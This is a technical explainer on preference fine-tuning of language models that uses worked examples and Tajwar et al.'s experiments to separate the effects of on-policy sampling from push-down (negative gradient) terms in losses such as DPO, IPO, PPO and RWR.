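# Experiments that separate on-policy sampling from negative gradients in preference fine-tuning

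## Preference fine-tuning and the two factors

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons. A person, or another model, reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one, and training then shifts the model towards responses like the preferred ones. The stage usually follows pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate high-quality responses. Preference fine-tuning is appealing partly because comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

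Preference fine-tuning methods differ in where their training responses come from. Some train on responses the model has just generated, and others on a dataset collected beforehand. The methods also differ in how the loss, the quantity that training minimises, treats a bad response. Some losses explicitly lower its probability, while others ignore it or give it little weight. Methods that do well often combine freshly generated responses with a loss that lowers the probability of bad ones, so their success does not show which of the two is responsible.

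### Comparisons, reward models and the KL penalty

A training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winning and losing). The prompt might be "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?", the preferred response "Blot the stain, then soak the shirt in cold water with a little detergent", and the rejected response "Run the shirt through a hot wash straight away".

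The language model under training is called the policy. It is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training starts from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, and keeps a frozen copy of it to measure how far the policy has moved. In the textbook procedure, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ also generates both responses in every pair. The labelled pairs form a dataset that stays fixed throughout training, which makes the training offline. A response that the current policy generates during training is an on-policy sample, and it becomes a stale sample once further updates have changed the policy.

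Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first turns the comparisons into a score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that every response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the difference between two rewards fixes the chance that one response beats the other:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives the better one an 88% chance. A reward model $r_\phi$ is a network, often the SFT model with one extra layer, that developers train to predict the labels by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. Researchers call it the proxy reward model because it only approximates what people prefer. In controlled experiments, they often check results against a separate scorer, the gold reward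 model, which they treat as the truth.

The policy then learns to produce responses with high scores, subject to a charge for leaving the reference policy behind:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy would seldom give. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, the policy can drift to responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy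 Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes the ultimate aim as the highest true reward with no constraint at all, and the penalty as protection against errors in the reward model. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats the divergence as a KL budget and compares how well methods perform at the same divergence from the reference policy.

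### Losses that need only a fixed dataset

The simplest option is supervised training on the preferred response, which goes by the name Pref-FT:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Pref-FT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

This is a positive-only loss. In the wine example, it raises the probability of the blotting advice and does not use the hot-wash advice. Probabilities sum to one, so the other responses must together lose the probability that the blotting advice gains, but the loss does not specifically target the hot-wash advice.

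Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both responses. Rafailov and colleagues began with the KL-penalised objective above, whose best policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, which makes it very expensive to estimate. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a classification loss on the policy, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training:

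$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Each log-ratio $\rho_\theta$ measures how much more likely a response has become since training began, and the loss falls as the gap between the two ratios widens. Both ratios start at zero, where the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the blotting advice and halves that of the hot wash, the gap becomes $\log 4$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops to 0.63. The loss would be the same if the blotting advice had become half as likely and the hot wash an eighth as likely, because it depends only on the gap. DPO is thus a contrastive loss that raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It contains a push-down term, which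 explicitly lowers the likelihood of $y_l$. Tajwar and colleagues call such a term a negative gradient.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified a weakness in DPO when the labels are one-sided. If $y_w$ always beats $y_l$, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy gives $y_l$ zero probability however large $\beta$ is. Small samples make this common. People may prefer a response 80% of the time, yet a handful of labels can easily show it winning every time. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the gap a finite target:

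$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^{2}\right]$$

With $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5, and the loss penalises overshooting it as much as falling short by the same amount. A larger $\tau$ means a smaller target and a policy closer to the reference. The push-down term is less visible in IPO than in DPO, but *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) splits the loss into a part that raises the log-probability of the accepted response and lowers that of the rejected one, and a part that regularises. The target is a margin over the reference policy's existing preference, so a policy can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still give the rejected response the higher probability if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ favoured it strongly enough, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024)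 shows.

### Methods that weight responses by reward

Best-of-N training, reward-weighted regression (RWR), REINFORCE and PPO use numerical scores. Suppose the policy generates four responses to the wine prompt and the reward model scores them 5, 4, 2 and 1. Each method turns these scores into its own multipliers on the log-probabilities of the responses.

Best-of-N training keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ responses and imitates it, with loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)$. When $N = 2$ and the two responses come from a fixed dataset of pairs, this is the same thing as Pref-FT. RWR keeps every response but weights it by its exponentiated reward:

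$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\!\Big(\frac{\bar r(x,y)}{\lambda}\Big) \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The temperature $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weights favour the best responses, and $\bar r$ is the normalised reward: the raw score minus the batch average, divided by the batch's standard deviation. REINFORCE, a basic algorithm from reinforcement learning, multiplies by the normalised reward directly and makes one update per fresh sample, with step size $\eta$:

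$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\bar r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also uses normalised rewards, but it can take several gradient steps on each batch. It multiplies each reward by the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. PPO clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1, so a response with a positive normalised reward stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen too far, and one with a negative normalised reward stops once its probability has fallen too far.

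If the four wine responses make up the whole batch, and $\lambda = 1$, the multipliers are as follows.

| Response | Raw reward | REINFORCE | RWR | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blot, then cold water and detergent | 5 | +1.10 | 2.99 | 1 |
| Blot, then cover with salt | 4 | +0.55 | 1.73 | 0 |
| Scrub hard with soap | 2 | −0.55 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Hot wash straight away | 1 | −1.10 | 0.33 | 0 |

All four raw rewards are positive, so multiplying by them would push up the probability of every sampled response. Subtracting the average makes the two weaker rewards negative, and REINFORCE then moves the parameters to make the scrubbing and the hot wash less likely. This is why Tajwar and colleagues count REINFORCE and PPO among the methods with a push-down term, although neither uses explicit pairs of good and bad responses. RWR's multiplier is an exponential, which is always positive, so RWR gives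 even the hot wash a weak push up.

Practitioners normalise rewards mainly to make the updates less noisy. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected REINFORCE update unchanged, so even with raw rewards, below-average responses would lose probability over many samples as better ones gained it. The same holds for RWR weights when every sample is drawn from the current policy. The signs in the loss therefore show whether it has a push-down term, but not which probabilities will fall during training.

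### Sorting the methods

Tajwar and colleagues classified the common methods by sample source and by whether the loss contains a push-down term. Their table lists DPO and IPO only as offline methods, but neither loss requires old data. One can draw two responses from the current policy, let a reward model pick the winner, and apply the same formula. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, introduced online-IPO on this plan, and Tajwar and colleagues themselves train on-policy versions of DPO and IPO later in their paper. With those added, the methods fall out like this:

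| | Positive-only loss | Loss with a push-down term |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Pref-FT, offline best-of-N, offline RWR | DPO, IPO |
| On-policy samples | online best-of-N, online RWR, ReST | REINFORCE, PPO, online DPO, online IPO |

ReST repeatedly samples from the policy and runs supervised training on the highest-scoring responses. The third column of the classification shows sample reuse, meaning whether a method makes more than one update on the same generated response. REINFORCE does not, while PPO, online RWR and ReST can. Reuse makes the distinction between on-policy and off-policy sampling less clear, because by the second update the sample comes from a slightly older version of the policy.

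### Why PPO against Pref-FT identifies neither factor

Comparing a model trained with PPO to one trained with Pref-FT would not separate the effects of the two factors, because the methods differ in both. PPO uses on-policy samples and a loss that lowers the probability of bad responses, while Pref-FT uses a fixed dataset and a positive-only loss.

Suppose PPO's win rate is ten percentage points higher. Fresh samples might account for all ten points, or the push-down term might, or each might contribute five. One change might even do harm that the other outweighs. Or neither change might help on its own, and the gain might appear only when both are present. This would be an extreme case of an interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on the setting of the other. A single difference in win rate is not enough to distinguish these cases, and repeating the comparison on more prompts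 or with larger models only measures the combined effect more precisely. PPO also differs in other ways, including its use of an explicit reward model and, in the usual implementation, a second network that estimates expected reward.

Comparing offline DPO with online RWR also fails to separate the two factors, because DPO has only the push-down term and RWR has only the fresh samples. A tie between them could mean that neither factor matters or that both matter about equally.

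Theory doesn't settle the question either. New samples are scored by a reward model trained on the same human comparisons that DPO or Pref-FT trains on directly, so they add no new human judgments. Tang and colleagues point out that this differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, where acting in the environment returns true rewards and has a well-established advantage. If the reward model limits performance, it is not obvious that generating new responses for it to score should help much.

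The two explanations imply very different compute requirements. If the push-down term accounts for most of the improvement, a team with an existing preference dataset can replace Pref-FT with DPO, which adds little more computation than evaluating a second response and a frozen reference model at each step. If on-policy samples account for it, the team has to train a reward model and generate text throughout training, and Rafailov and colleagues list sampling inside the training loop among the reasons RLHF requires significant computation. The answer also affects whether a developer can rely on public preference datasets or should collect comparisons of responses sampled from its own current model. A method that needs more computation per update can still finish sooner. On one of the synthetic tasks of Tajwar and colleagues, on-policy DPO took 0.4 hours to reach a solution that took offline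 DPO 1.3 hours.

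## Designing an experiment that separates the two factors

To separate the two factors, an experimenter trains the policy with every combination of response source and loss type. This takes four training runs, or four groups of runs if the experimenter uses several random seeds. The invented win rates below show how to read the results.

| Invented win rates against one fixed opponent | Positive-only loss | Loss with a push-down term | Effect of the push-down term |
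|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | 50% | 58% | +8 |
| On-policy samples | 55% | 70% | +15 |
| Effect of on-policy samples | +5 | +12 | Interaction: +7 |

Each factor has two simple effects, one for each setting of the other factor. Here the push-down term adds 8 points when the policy trains on the fixed dataset and 15 points when it trains on on-policy samples. On-policy samples add 5 points under a positive-only loss and 12 under a loss with a push-down term. The interaction is the difference between a factor's two simple effects:

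$$I = (Y_{11} - Y_{10}) - (Y_{01} - Y_{00})$$

$Y$ is the win rate. Its first subscript is 1 when the samples are on-policy, and its second is 1 when the loss has a push-down term. The two push-down effects differ by 15 − 8 = 7, and the two sampling effects differ by the same amount, 12 − 5 = 7.

Comparing PPO with Pref-FT covers only two opposite corners of this table, so it would show the total gain of 20 points but not how much comes from on-policy sampling alone (5), the push-down term alone (8) and the combination of the two (7). If the experiment left out only the bottom-right cell, an experimenter who assumed that the two effects simply add up would predict 63% there, which is 7 points too low. Averages can also mislead, because the push-down term adds 11.5 points on average, but a team that can only train offline should expect 8.

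The interaction is the noisiest number in the table because it combines the errors of all four cells. If each cell's win rate comes from its own set of 1,000 prompts, its standard error is about 1.5 points. The standard error of a simple effect is then about 2.2 points and that of the interaction about 3.1, so an estimate of 7 is only a little over two standard errors from zero. Using the same prompts in every cell usually reduces the error, since a prompt that is hard for one policy tends to be hard for the others. These standard errors leave out the variation between training runs, which only repeated runs can measure.

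An interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the win rate were 80% with neither factor, 90% with either one alone and 95% with both. In percentage points the interaction is −5, so each factor seems to help less when the other is present. In log-odds (the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses) it is −0.06, which is close to zero. The experimenter should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

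### Choosing the source of responses

"On-policy" and "offline" are the ends of a range, and each point on it brings other changes along.

| Source | Who generates the responses | What else the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Often people or other models, before training | Style, length, quality and variety; often the judge too, if people labelled the dataset and a reward model labels new samples |
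| Reference policy | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, before or during training | Very little at first, when the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical; later, the responses keep their starting quality while the policy moves on |
| Stale samples | The policy as it was some updates ago | The age of the responses and, if the policy trains on them repeatedly, how many distinct responses it sees |
| Current policy | The policy after its latest update | Each new response needs a score, and the reward model may be wrong about responses unlike those it learned from |

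Switching from a fixed dataset of other models' responses to on-policy samples changes nearly everything in the right-hand column at once. Building the fixed dataset from reference-policy samples instead removes the difference in authorship, so the comparison comes closer to measuring the value of refreshing the responses. Relabelling the fixed dataset with the reward model that scores the new samples removes the difference in judge.

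An experiment can vary staleness in small steps, and Tajwar and colleagues wrote an algorithm with separate settings for doing so. It draws $B$ responses from the policy, splits them into minibatches of size $M$, makes one update per minibatch and passes over the whole batch $T$ times before drawing again. With $M = 64$, $B = 256$ and $T = 1$, the policy makes four updates per batch, and the last of them uses responses that are three updates old. Setting $B = 64$ and $T = 4$ gives the same maximum age, but all four updates then use the same 64 responses. Raising $B$ therefore changes only the age of the samples, while raising $T$ also reduces the amount of new text per update. Tajwar and colleagues kept $M$ fixed because a different minibatch size would change the noise in each gradient.

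### Choosing how to change the loss

Tajwar and colleagues describe contrastive losses by the direction in which they move the parameters:

$$c_1\, g_w - c_2\, g_l, \qquad g_w = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x), \quad g_l = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

The vector $g_w$ is the direction that increases the probability of the preferred response fastest, and $g_l$ is the same for the rejected response. The weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the loss. A positive-only loss has $c_2 = 0$. DPO and IPO both have $c_1 = c_2$, although IPO's weights turn negative once the gap between the log-ratios exceeds its target.

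Replacing DPO with Pref-FT removes the push-down term but also changes $c_1$. In DPO, both weights equal $\beta$ times a sigmoid that starts at one half and shrinks as the gap widens. With $\beta = 0.1$ they start at 0.05, whereas in Pref-FT $c_1$ is always 1. Pref-FT also doesn't use the reference policy after the first step. A closer comparison keeps DPO's formula for $c_1$ and sets $c_2$ to zero by blocking the gradient through $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. Even then, $c_1$ diverges between the two runs because the gap grows at different rates.

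Multiplying $c_2$ by a factor such as 0, 0.5 or 1 shows whether a stronger push-down term has a larger effect. In methods that use numerical rewards, the equivalent is to rescale the negative multipliers. Shifting the baseline, the amount subtracted from every reward, is less clean because strengthening the push down also weakens the push up. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) works this out for rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a quarter of the responses succeed and the baseline is the average reward, each success has weight 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Raising the baseline by 0.1 changes these weights to 0.65 and −0.35.

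*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of losses that weights good and bad responses separately. Comparing three of these losses avoids this problem, because all three treat good responses as supervised training does and differ only in the weight on bad ones. A weight of zero gives supervised training on the good responses alone, and a weight of one gives plain REINFORCE on old data. In the paper's own method, TOPR, the weight is the bad response's current probability divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, capped at 1, so the push against a bad response fades as training makes the response less likely.

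The opposite approach is to add a push-down term to a positive-only method. Tajwar and colleagues did this with best-of-N, leaving the positive half of the loss unchanged. The new term adds a second response to each update and a coefficient to tune. Its form also matters. Minimising $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ directly gives the log-probability gradient a constant weight. Unlikelihood training, which Tajwar and colleagues cite as the model for their term, usually minimises $-\log(1 - \pi_\theta)$ for each unwanted token. The weight is then $\pi_\theta/(1-\pi_\theta)$, which is 1.5 for a token with probability 0.6 and about 0.01 for one with probability 0.01.

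### What the push-down term does in one step

Suppose the parameters move a small distance $\eta$ along $c_1 g_w - c_2 g_l$. To a first approximation, each log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with that step:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\,\big(c_1 \|g_w\|^2 - c_2\, g_l \cdot g_w\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx \eta\,\big(c_1\, g_l \cdot g_w - c_2 \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

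The push-down term contributes the parts containing $c_2$. Subtracting the second line from the first gives its contribution to the margin, $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$:

$$\eta\, c_2 \big(\|g_l\|^2 - g_l \cdot g_w\big)$$

So the term widens the margin whenever $\|g_l\|^2 > g_l \cdot g_w$. (Tajwar and colleagues print $c_1$ in front of $\|g_l\|^2$ in their proof. The subtraction gives $c_2$, but their conclusion still holds.) The term makes the preferred response itself likelier only under the stricter condition $g_l \cdot g_w < 0$, because its contribution there is $-\eta\, c_2\, g_l \cdot g_w$. The dot product is negative when making one response likelier tends to make the other less likely. It is often positive for responses with similar wording, since a parameter change that makes a shared phrase likelier raises the likelihood of both.

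Suppose $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 4$, $g_l \cdot g_w = 1.5$ and $c_1 = 1$. Without a push-down term ($c_2 = 0$), the preferred log-probability rises by $\eta$ and the rejected one by $1.5\eta$, so the margin shrinks even though the policy trains only on the preferred response. With $c_2 = 1$, both log-probabilities fall, the preferred one by $0.5\eta$ and the rejected one by $2.5\eta$, so the margin grows by $2\eta$.

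Tajwar and colleagues proved that a suitable rejected response always exists. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over responses drawn from the policy, so the average of $\|g_l\|^2 - g_l \cdot g_w$ equals the average of $\|g_l\|^2$, which cannot be negative. At least one response must therefore meet the margin condition or lie exactly on its boundary, but the rejected response in a particular dataset may not meet it.

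Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, examined the whole DPO step, where the two weights are equal. The preferred response's probability rises if the dot product $g_l \cdot g_w$ is below $\|g_w\|^2$, and the rejected response's probability falls if the dot product is below $\|g_l\|^2$. If only one condition holds, both probabilities move in the same direction while the margin still widens. In their experiments, the rejected gradient was often larger, and both probabilities fell. They also found that the dot product grows as the two responses share more tokens. The effect of the push-down term can therefore depend on the source of the data, because two samples from one policy may share more wording than a person's answer and a model's.

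### Why the baseline matters only on old data

There is a more basic dependence between the factors, and a policy with only a few possible responses is enough to derive it. Give each whole response its own score $z_i$, called a logit, and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient of $\log p_i$ with respect to the logits is $e_i - p$, where $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. If responses come from a distribution $\mu$, have rewards $r_i$, and the method subtracts a constant baseline $b$, the expected update is

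$$\sum_i \mu_i (r_i - b)(e_i - p) \;=\; \sum_i \mu_i r_i (e_i - p) \;-\; b\,(\mu - p)$$

When the samples are on-policy, $\mu = p$, so the last term vanishes and the baseline affects only the variance of the gradient estimate. On off-policy data, a positive baseline lowers the logits of responses that are more common in the data than under the policy and raises the rest. This pushes the policy away from the data regardless of the rewards, while a negative baseline pulls it towards the data.

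In the wine example, suppose the only possible responses are the blotting advice (preferred), the hot wash (rejected) and a suggestion to visit a dry cleaner. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, and the blotting advice has reward 1 while the others have reward 0. A fixed dataset contains the blotting advice and the hot wash equally often and doesn't include the dry cleaner suggestion. With $b = 0$, the expected update to the three logits is (0.40, −0.30, −0.10), which only imitates the blotting advice. With $b = 0.5$, it is (0.25, −0.25, 0), so the baseline has turned a positive-only loss into a contrastive one that pushes the blotting advice up and the hot wash down equally. With on-policy samples, the expected update is (0.16, −0.12, −0.04) for both baselines.

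The same reasoning covers the pairs in online DPO. The gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$ belong to two independent samples from the current policy, so their expected sum is zero and $\mathbb{E}[g_l] = -\mathbb{E}[g_w]$. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constant, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[c_1 g_w - c_2 g_l] = (c_1 + c_2)\,\mathbb{E}[g_w]$$

On fresh pairs, removing the push-down term shortens the expected step but doesn't change its direction. DPO weights every pair equally while the policy still equals the reference policy, so its first update on fresh pairs points the same way, on average, as best-of-2 training. Any early advantage over best-of-2 must therefore come from a longer step or less noise, though changing weights can also contribute later. The experimenter has to tune the learning rate separately in each cell, or the comparison will partly measure step size. On a fixed dataset, the log-probability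 gradients of the preferred and rejected responses need not cancel on average, so the push-down term can also change the direction of the expected step.

With fresh samples and a fixed baseline, setting REINFORCE's negative multipliers to zero is equivalent to training on a new reward that treats all below-baseline responses as equally bad. The policy therefore no longer learns to prefer the better of two such responses.

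Several later papers derive the same result about baselines in other ways. Le Roux and colleagues show that a baseline on old data acts as a KL penalty or bonus relative to the distribution that generated the data. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline below the average reward is the same as adding a term that trains the policy to imitate an older policy's responses. An offline experiment that raises the baseline to strengthen the push-down term therefore also weakens the regularization that keeps the policy close to its data.

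Importance weighting can restore the on-policy result. Weighting each sample in proportion to $p_i/\mu_i$ turns the expectation into an average over the current policy, so the baseline term vanishes again. This works only if every response the policy might give also appears in the data, and it is very noisy for long responses because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. A ratio of 1.01 per token produces a weight of about 20 over 300 tokens.

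*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) proves that, within a broad class of updates on old data, only two kinds leave an optimal policy unchanged. One uses importance weighting over the whole response, and the other combines a KL penalty with a particular baseline. At the optimum, the reward minus the KL penalty is the same for every response, and in the notation used earlier it equals $\beta \log Z(x)$. Setting the baseline to that value makes every multiplier zero, so the update stops. With another baseline and no importance weights, the update can change even an optimal policy. If REINFORCE does badly on a fixed dataset, the cause may therefore be a poor baseline, and the result would be weak evidence about push-down terms in general.

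### When the rejected response is already unlikely

The effect of a push-down term also depends on how likely the policy was to give the rejected response before the update. The table shows a single step of size 0.5 using only the push-down term, so the logits change by $-0.5\,(e_l - p)$. The two starting policies give the blotting advice the same probability.

| Response | Hot wash common: before | After | Hot wash rare: before | After |
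|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blotting (preferred) | 0.20 | 0.237 | 0.20 | 0.158 |
| Hot wash (rejected) | 0.60 | 0.526 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Dry cleaner (other) | 0.20 | 0.237 | 0.79 | 0.838 |

When the hot wash is common, the other two responses share the probability it loses. When it is rare, it has almost no probability to lose, but the step still raises each of the other logits in proportion to that response's current probability. The dry cleaner therefore gains most, and the blotting advice loses probability to it. The gradient condition predicts both results, since $g_l \cdot g_w$ is −0.36 in the first case and +0.45 in the second, and the margin widens in both cases.

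A policy that generates its own training data would suggest the hot wash in 60% of samples in the first case and 1% in the second, so it would seldom take the harmful step. A fixed dataset contains the hot wash equally often, however likely the policy currently is to suggest it. Le Roux and colleagues point out that plain REINFORCE on old data can keep improving its objective without limit by driving a single bad response towards zero probability. With on-policy samples, such a response soon stops appearing.

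In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this shift of probability to the most likely response the squeezing effect. They proved that a push-down step on a softmax always lowers the target's probability and raises that of the most likely other option. If the distribution is very concentrated, the probability of everything except that one option tends to fall. The effect is stronger when the target was already unlikely, and they use this to explain why on-policy sampling matters for losses with a large push-down term.

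The proof covers only the push-down term. In the three-response policy, a contrastive step with equal weights changes the logits by (+0.5, −0.5, 0), because the two $p$ terms cancel. The probability of the blotting advice then rises from 0.20 to 0.293, even when the hot wash is rare. However, a language model applies a softmax at every token. After the first word on which two responses differ, their contexts also differ, so the terms no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland left the combined effect to future work, so whether squeezing dominates in practice must be tested experimentally.

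Their experiments suggest that it can. They trained Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-likelihoods of many kinds of response, including rephrasings that were not in the training data. Under offline DPO, nearly all of these log-likelihoods fell. To find where the probability had gone, the researchers looked at the model's single most likely token at each position of the preferred response. The total log-likelihood of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. Responses lost likelihood faster during DPO when the model had first had longer supervised training, which makes its predictions more concentrated.

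Ren and Sutherland also tried to weaken the squeezing effect by running supervised training on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones would start out more likely. With ChatGPT as the judge, this model won 47% of comparisons with a conventionally trained one before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, its win rate rose from 47% to 60%. This fits the explanation, but the extra training also gave the model a different starting policy and twice as many responses to learn from. The runs used offline DPO, so they did not directly test whether on-policy samples prevent squeezing.

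A falling likelihood for the rejected response is not evidence of a push-down term either. From the policy that favours the hot wash, a positive-only step of the same size on the blotting advice cuts the hot wash's probability from 0.60 to 0.481, because probabilities must sum to one. This is a larger drop than the push-down step caused. Ren and Sutherland saw the same effect in language models during supervised training on preferred responses. The likelihood of random strings of words fell throughout, while the likelihood of the rejected responses rose slightly at first, because they resembled the preferred ones, and then fell.

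## Tajwar et al. 2024: varying the samples, the loss and both

Tajwar et al. (2024) varied the source of the samples, then the loss, then both together. They expected the results to depend on how often the reference policy already gives the best responses. If it gives them often, training has to shift little probability, and supervised learning on a fixed dataset may be enough. If it almost never gives them, on-policy samples and a negative gradient should matter more.

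### The tasks

The smallest task is a bandit problem, in which the policy gives one response to a prompt, receives one reward and moves on to the next prompt. The prompt is a single token from a vocabulary of 100, and the response is a sequence of ten tokens. Each token earns a reward that depends on its number $a$, from 0 to 99, and the response earns the mean of its ten token rewards. There are two reward functions, which differ only in where they peak:

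$$R_1(a) = \exp\!\Big(-\Big(\frac{a-70}{10}\Big)^2\Big), \qquad R_2(a) = \exp\!\Big(-\Big(\frac{a-20}{10}\Big)^2\Big)$$

A token's reward is 1 at the peak, 0.37 ten places away and almost zero 25 places away. The reference policy draws each token from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, centred near token 15. Token 20 is common, and token 70 is about an eighth as likely, so a response of ten 20s is around a billion times as likely as a response of ten 70s. The policy is a small transformer with 0.9 million parameters. It trains on the true reward, so errors in a reward model cannot affect the result.

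The next tasks use a language model and a true reward that depends only on the length of the response. The policy never trains on this reward directly. It learns from preference pairs, or from a proxy reward model fitted to them, while the experimenters track the true reward throughout. Tajwar and colleagues built three versions:

| Task | Best response | Under the reference policy, the best responses are | Preference dataset |
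|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | As short as possible | Rare | Similar to the reference policy's own responses |
| Mode Length | Close to the dataset's average length, 203 | Common | Similar to the reference policy's own responses |
| Skew Length | As short as possible | Rare | 95% cut to random, mostly short lengths; 5% ordinary SFT responses |

Min Length differs from Mode Length in how common the best responses are, and from Skew Length in how closely the dataset resembles the reference policy. Tajwar et al. did not test the fourth combination, in which the best responses are common but the dataset is unlike the reference policy. The length tasks therefore cannot show whether a mismatched dataset matters when the reference policy is already good.

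The full-scale tasks used ordinary instructions. For AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback, the reference policy was Pythia-1.4B. It generated two responses to each prompt, and a gold reward model chose the better one. For UltraFeedback, the responses came from other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The reference policy was Mistral-7B after supervised training on GPT-3.5 responses, and the gold reward model was UltraRM, which is based on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

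Tajwar and colleagues expected real preference data to resemble Min Length more than Mode Length, because earlier work had found that preference labels favour much longer responses than people usually write. The reference policy would then rarely produce the best responses.

### Making the samples older

The sampling experiments used only online methods and varied how old the responses were when the policy trained on them. They did this by raising the batch size while keeping the minibatches at 64, which changes only the age of the responses. In the largest batch, 256, the responses were at most three updates old.

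On the bandit, best-of-N training learned faster and reached a higher reward when it drew small batches often. Larger batches hurt performance much less under $R_2$, where the best tokens are already common. The KL divergence between the current policy and the policy that had generated the data peaked higher with larger batches, which confirms that they made the data more off-policy.

PPO behaved the same way on the length tasks, with batches of 64, 128, 192 and 256. In Min Length, smaller batches produced shorter responses after the same number of updates. In Skew Length, the gaps in proxy reward between batch sizes were larger still. Batch size made little difference in Mode Length. RWR and REINFORCE showed broadly the same pattern, though some of their runs were unstable. On AlpacaFarm, both methods reached a higher gold reward with fresher samples.

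RWR's result matters most for separating the two factors. RWR improved with fresher samples even though its loss is positive-only, so the benefit of fresh samples doesn't depend on a push-down term. The true or gold reward also improved, so fresher samples did more than help the policy exploit mistakes in the proxy reward model, even though that model was trained on the same comparisons that the offline methods use.

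Three updates is very little, however, compared with the age of responses in a fixed dataset, which grow older throughout training. The size of the effect also depends on how far each update moves the policy, and therefore on the learning rate. These runs show that slightly stale samples can be worse than fresh ones, but they don't measure the difference between fresh samples and a fixed dataset. Tajwar and colleagues also didn't compare the size of the effect across losses, so the runs don't show whether fresh samples help more when the loss has a push-down term.

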